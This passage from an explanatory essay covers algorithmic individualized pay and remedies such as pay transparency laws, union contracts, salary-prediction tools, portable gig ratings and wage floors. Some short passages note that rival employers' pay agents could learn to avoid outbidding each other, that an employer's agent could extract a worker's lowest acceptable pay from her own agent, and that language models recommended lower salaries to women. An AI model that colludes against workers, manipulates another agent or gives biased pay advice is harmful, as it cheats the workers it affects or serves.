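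The law does little to limit individualized pay. The employer in the example could truthfully advertise "$10 to $24 an hour" and then offer each applicant the least they would accept. Colorado prohibits ranges that an employer doesn't genuinely expect to use, but this employer would use the whole range. Arnold and colleagues found no change in how much pay varied within firms or occupations.

Rival employers can also see advertised pay, and their agents could match a raise the morning it appears. In some product markets, published prices have helped sellers collude. Colorado's results suggest that disclosure increased competition more than it helped employers collude, but they come from 2021, when far fewer employers could have used agents to monitor each other's advertisements.

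The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive goes further by requiring employers to tell applicants about pay early on and forbidding them to ask what an applicant earned before. Employees can ask how their employer sets their pay and what colleagues doing the same or equivalent work earn on average. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put these rules into national law. By 18 September only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully done so, as Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) reports, and the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings against the other 22. Spain followed with a decree-law that took effect on 19 November, according to Littler's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026).

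The ban on asking about past pay removes one of the best clues to a reservation wage, although an applicant may still mention her $14 wage at the bakery, and an agent can estimate her reservation wage from other data. The right to know average pay is less useful here. The directive mainly targets unequal pay between women and men, which an average can reveal. But tailored offers can leave the average unchanged, so a worker paid $10 would learn that she is underpaid but not why.

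### What unions have bargained for

A union can replace fourteen separate negotiations with one. If it negotiates a single rate of $20 in the worked example, the employer hires ten people and worker surplus is $50. The union also has an advantage over a legislature, because union members know the work and would lose their own jobs if the rate were too high. But the union has less reason to worry about applicants whom the employer would have hired at $18.

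Union contracts can also restrict the software. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports an early 2025 survey of 1,634 American union members, in which 38 percent said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or monitoring. The most common provision was a duty to notify workers about such tools, which 23 percent reported, and 12 percent reported a right to correct data. Another 42 percent did not know whether their contract covered the subject, so the true share with a provision could be considerably higher.

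None of the six provisions in the survey limits how software sets pay. One of them, a right to dispute decisions, might help a worker whose pay had been cut, but notice alone would leave the employer free to offer her less than a colleague. Newer contracts were no more likely to have these terms. Fifty-one percent of members whose union last bargained in 2021 or earlier reported at least one, compared with 36 percent of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025.

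Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have such terms, as were unions that invited members to bargaining sessions. Hertel-Fernandez cautions that this does not prove cause and effect. Members of these unions may simply know their contracts better.

Employers can use monitoring software against unions too. Surveys of organizers cited by Hertel-Fernandez found that employers did so in 14 percent of private-sector union elections between 1999 and 2003 and in 32 percent between 2016 and 2021. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power* (2026) argues that AI will make these tactics cheaper. Most American gig workers have no federal right to bargain collectively in the first place, because they are classed as independent contractors.

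### Advice and agents on the worker's side

Workers can also use software of their own. Websites such as Glassdoor collect salaries from their users and estimate what an employer pays. *Who Benefits from Salary Prediction Tools*, by Kamp, Creel and Fazelpour, simulates a market in which 100 equally productive workers and five firms learn to negotiate by trial and error. In the riskier version, a worker whose pay request is refused has a 50 percent chance of losing their job.

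In that version, when workers knew only their own wage, average pay mostly ended up at around a fifth of what they brought in. When they had a prediction tool, they asked for more money in about 70 percent of rounds, compared with 15 to 28 percent without one, and average pay was higher. Average pay was highest when firms also posted salary ranges.

The gains were uneven. Kamp and colleagues ran markets in which one group of workers started on higher pay and spent longer trying out different requests. In four of six such markets, the tool on its own left wider pay gaps between the groups than posted ranges did. The tool encouraged everyone to negotiate, which most helped the workers who were already better at it. A posted range gives timid applicants the same information as confident ones, without requiring them to risk their jobs to get it.

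The simulation leaves out much of what gives real employers their power. Its jobs differ only in pay, so workers never stay in a job because it is close to home, and its firms never make counteroffers. It shows how better information can help workers negotiate, but because of these omissions, the size of its effects cannot be used to predict actual pay.

An AI agent could negotiate for the worker as well as advise her. For example, it could turn down a driver's early offers so that the company does not learn how little she would accept. Software could do this automatically on every trip, which few people could keep up. Drivers with savings would gain the most, because they could afford to go without income while the agent turned down offers.

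An agent bargaining for a worker would need to know the lowest pay she would accept, and an employer's agent might get it to reveal that figure. Language models may not be well suited to the job, since several of them recommended lower salary targets to women than to equally qualified men. Kamp and colleagues cite research in which models gave no better negotiating advice than traditional handbooks.

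A single agent working for thousands of couriers could compare their offers for the same trip and detect within days whether pay was being tailored to individual couriers. It could also tell them all to refuse trips below a certain rate, much as a union would, but American contractors who set a minimum price together may be breaking antitrust law.

### Making it easier to leave

An employer that knows everyone's reservation wage has to pay more when those reservation wages rise. Suppose each of the fourteen workers' best alternative improves by $2 an hour. With perfect individual offers, two people leave for something better than $24, and the other twelve each earn $2 more, so the person on $10 now gets $12. The twelve still have zero surplus because it is now measured against a better alternative.

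Portable ratings could make it easier for gig workers to switch platforms. A courier with a rating of 4.9 from 3,000 deliveries starts with no rating when she joins another app. If that would cost her $2 an hour in worse trips, her current app can pay her $2 an hour less before she leaves. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives workers a right to take their ratings and reviews with them, but it does not require rival platforms to honour them.

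Letting a courier take her records to another app could help or hurt her, depending on what they include. If a second employer can see how well she works, it can bid for her, as in the earlier case where a woman's pay rose from $14 to $21 once both employers knew her situation. But if the records also listed every offer she had accepted, the new app would know how little it could pay her. Her bad ratings would also move with her, including unfair ones that she can now escape by starting again.

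Non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a competitor for some time after they leave, have the opposite effect. If a barista earning $17 cannot work at another café, her best alternative may be unfamiliar shop work at $12. Employers argue that the clauses protect trade secrets and make it worthwhile to train staff. That defence is reasonable for some engineers but harder to make for baristas. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule against most non-competes in 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside before it took effect.

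Gig platforms can discourage switching even when the contract doesn't restrict it. Domingo, the driver who was one trip short of a $100 bonus, would have missed it if he had spent the rest of the evening on another app. Requiring platforms to pay such bonuses in proportion to trips completed would remove this penalty, but drivers who reliably reach the target might then get smaller bonuses.

The best evidence for this group of remedies is the study of Uber drivers in which access to Lyft cut the markdown from 68 percent to about 50 percent. Few other measures have been shown to have as large an effect, but a 50 percent markdown is still large, and a third app might reduce it by less than the second did. New platforms also struggle to get started, because passengers won't use an app with few drivers and drivers won't wait on one with few passengers. Even a successful newcomer may not raise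 wages much if the rivals' pay agents learn not to outbid each other.

### The use of power and the power itself

Some of these remedies restrict how an employer uses its power over wages, while others reduce that power by making workers more willing to leave. The table shows several of them applied to the employer that knows all fourteen reservation wages.

| Remedy | What it changes | Workers hired | Employer earns | Worker surplus | Lowest wage |
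|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 14 | $98 | $0 | $10 |
| Ban on individual offers | Use of power | 7 | $49 | $24.50 | $17 |
| Floor of $17 | Use of power | 14 | $73.50 | $24.50 | $17 |
| Floor of $20 | Use of power | 14 | $48 | $50 | $20 |
| Union rate of $20 for everyone | Use of power | 10 | $40 | $50 | $20 |
| Alternatives better by $2 | The power itself | 12 | $72 | $0 | $12 |

The effect of pay disclosure depends on who learns what. Letting workers compare pay with colleagues mainly limits how employers use their monopsony power, because it makes unequal offers expensive. Advertising pay can reduce the power itself by showing workers jobs they did not know about.

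The floors look best partly because the example assumes that everyone brings in $24 and that the employer can respond only by changing wages or hiring. A company can respond to a floor in other ways, such as the lockouts in New York. It is less able to do this when workers can easily leave, because a driver locked out of one app can open another. Giving workers better alternatives also doesn't require an official to estimate what the work is worth or update a rate every year.

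Jobs at other firms help only people who can take them. The cleaner described earlier can reach only two employers, and a third firm across the city would not change that. A wage floor would cover her at both employers she can reach.
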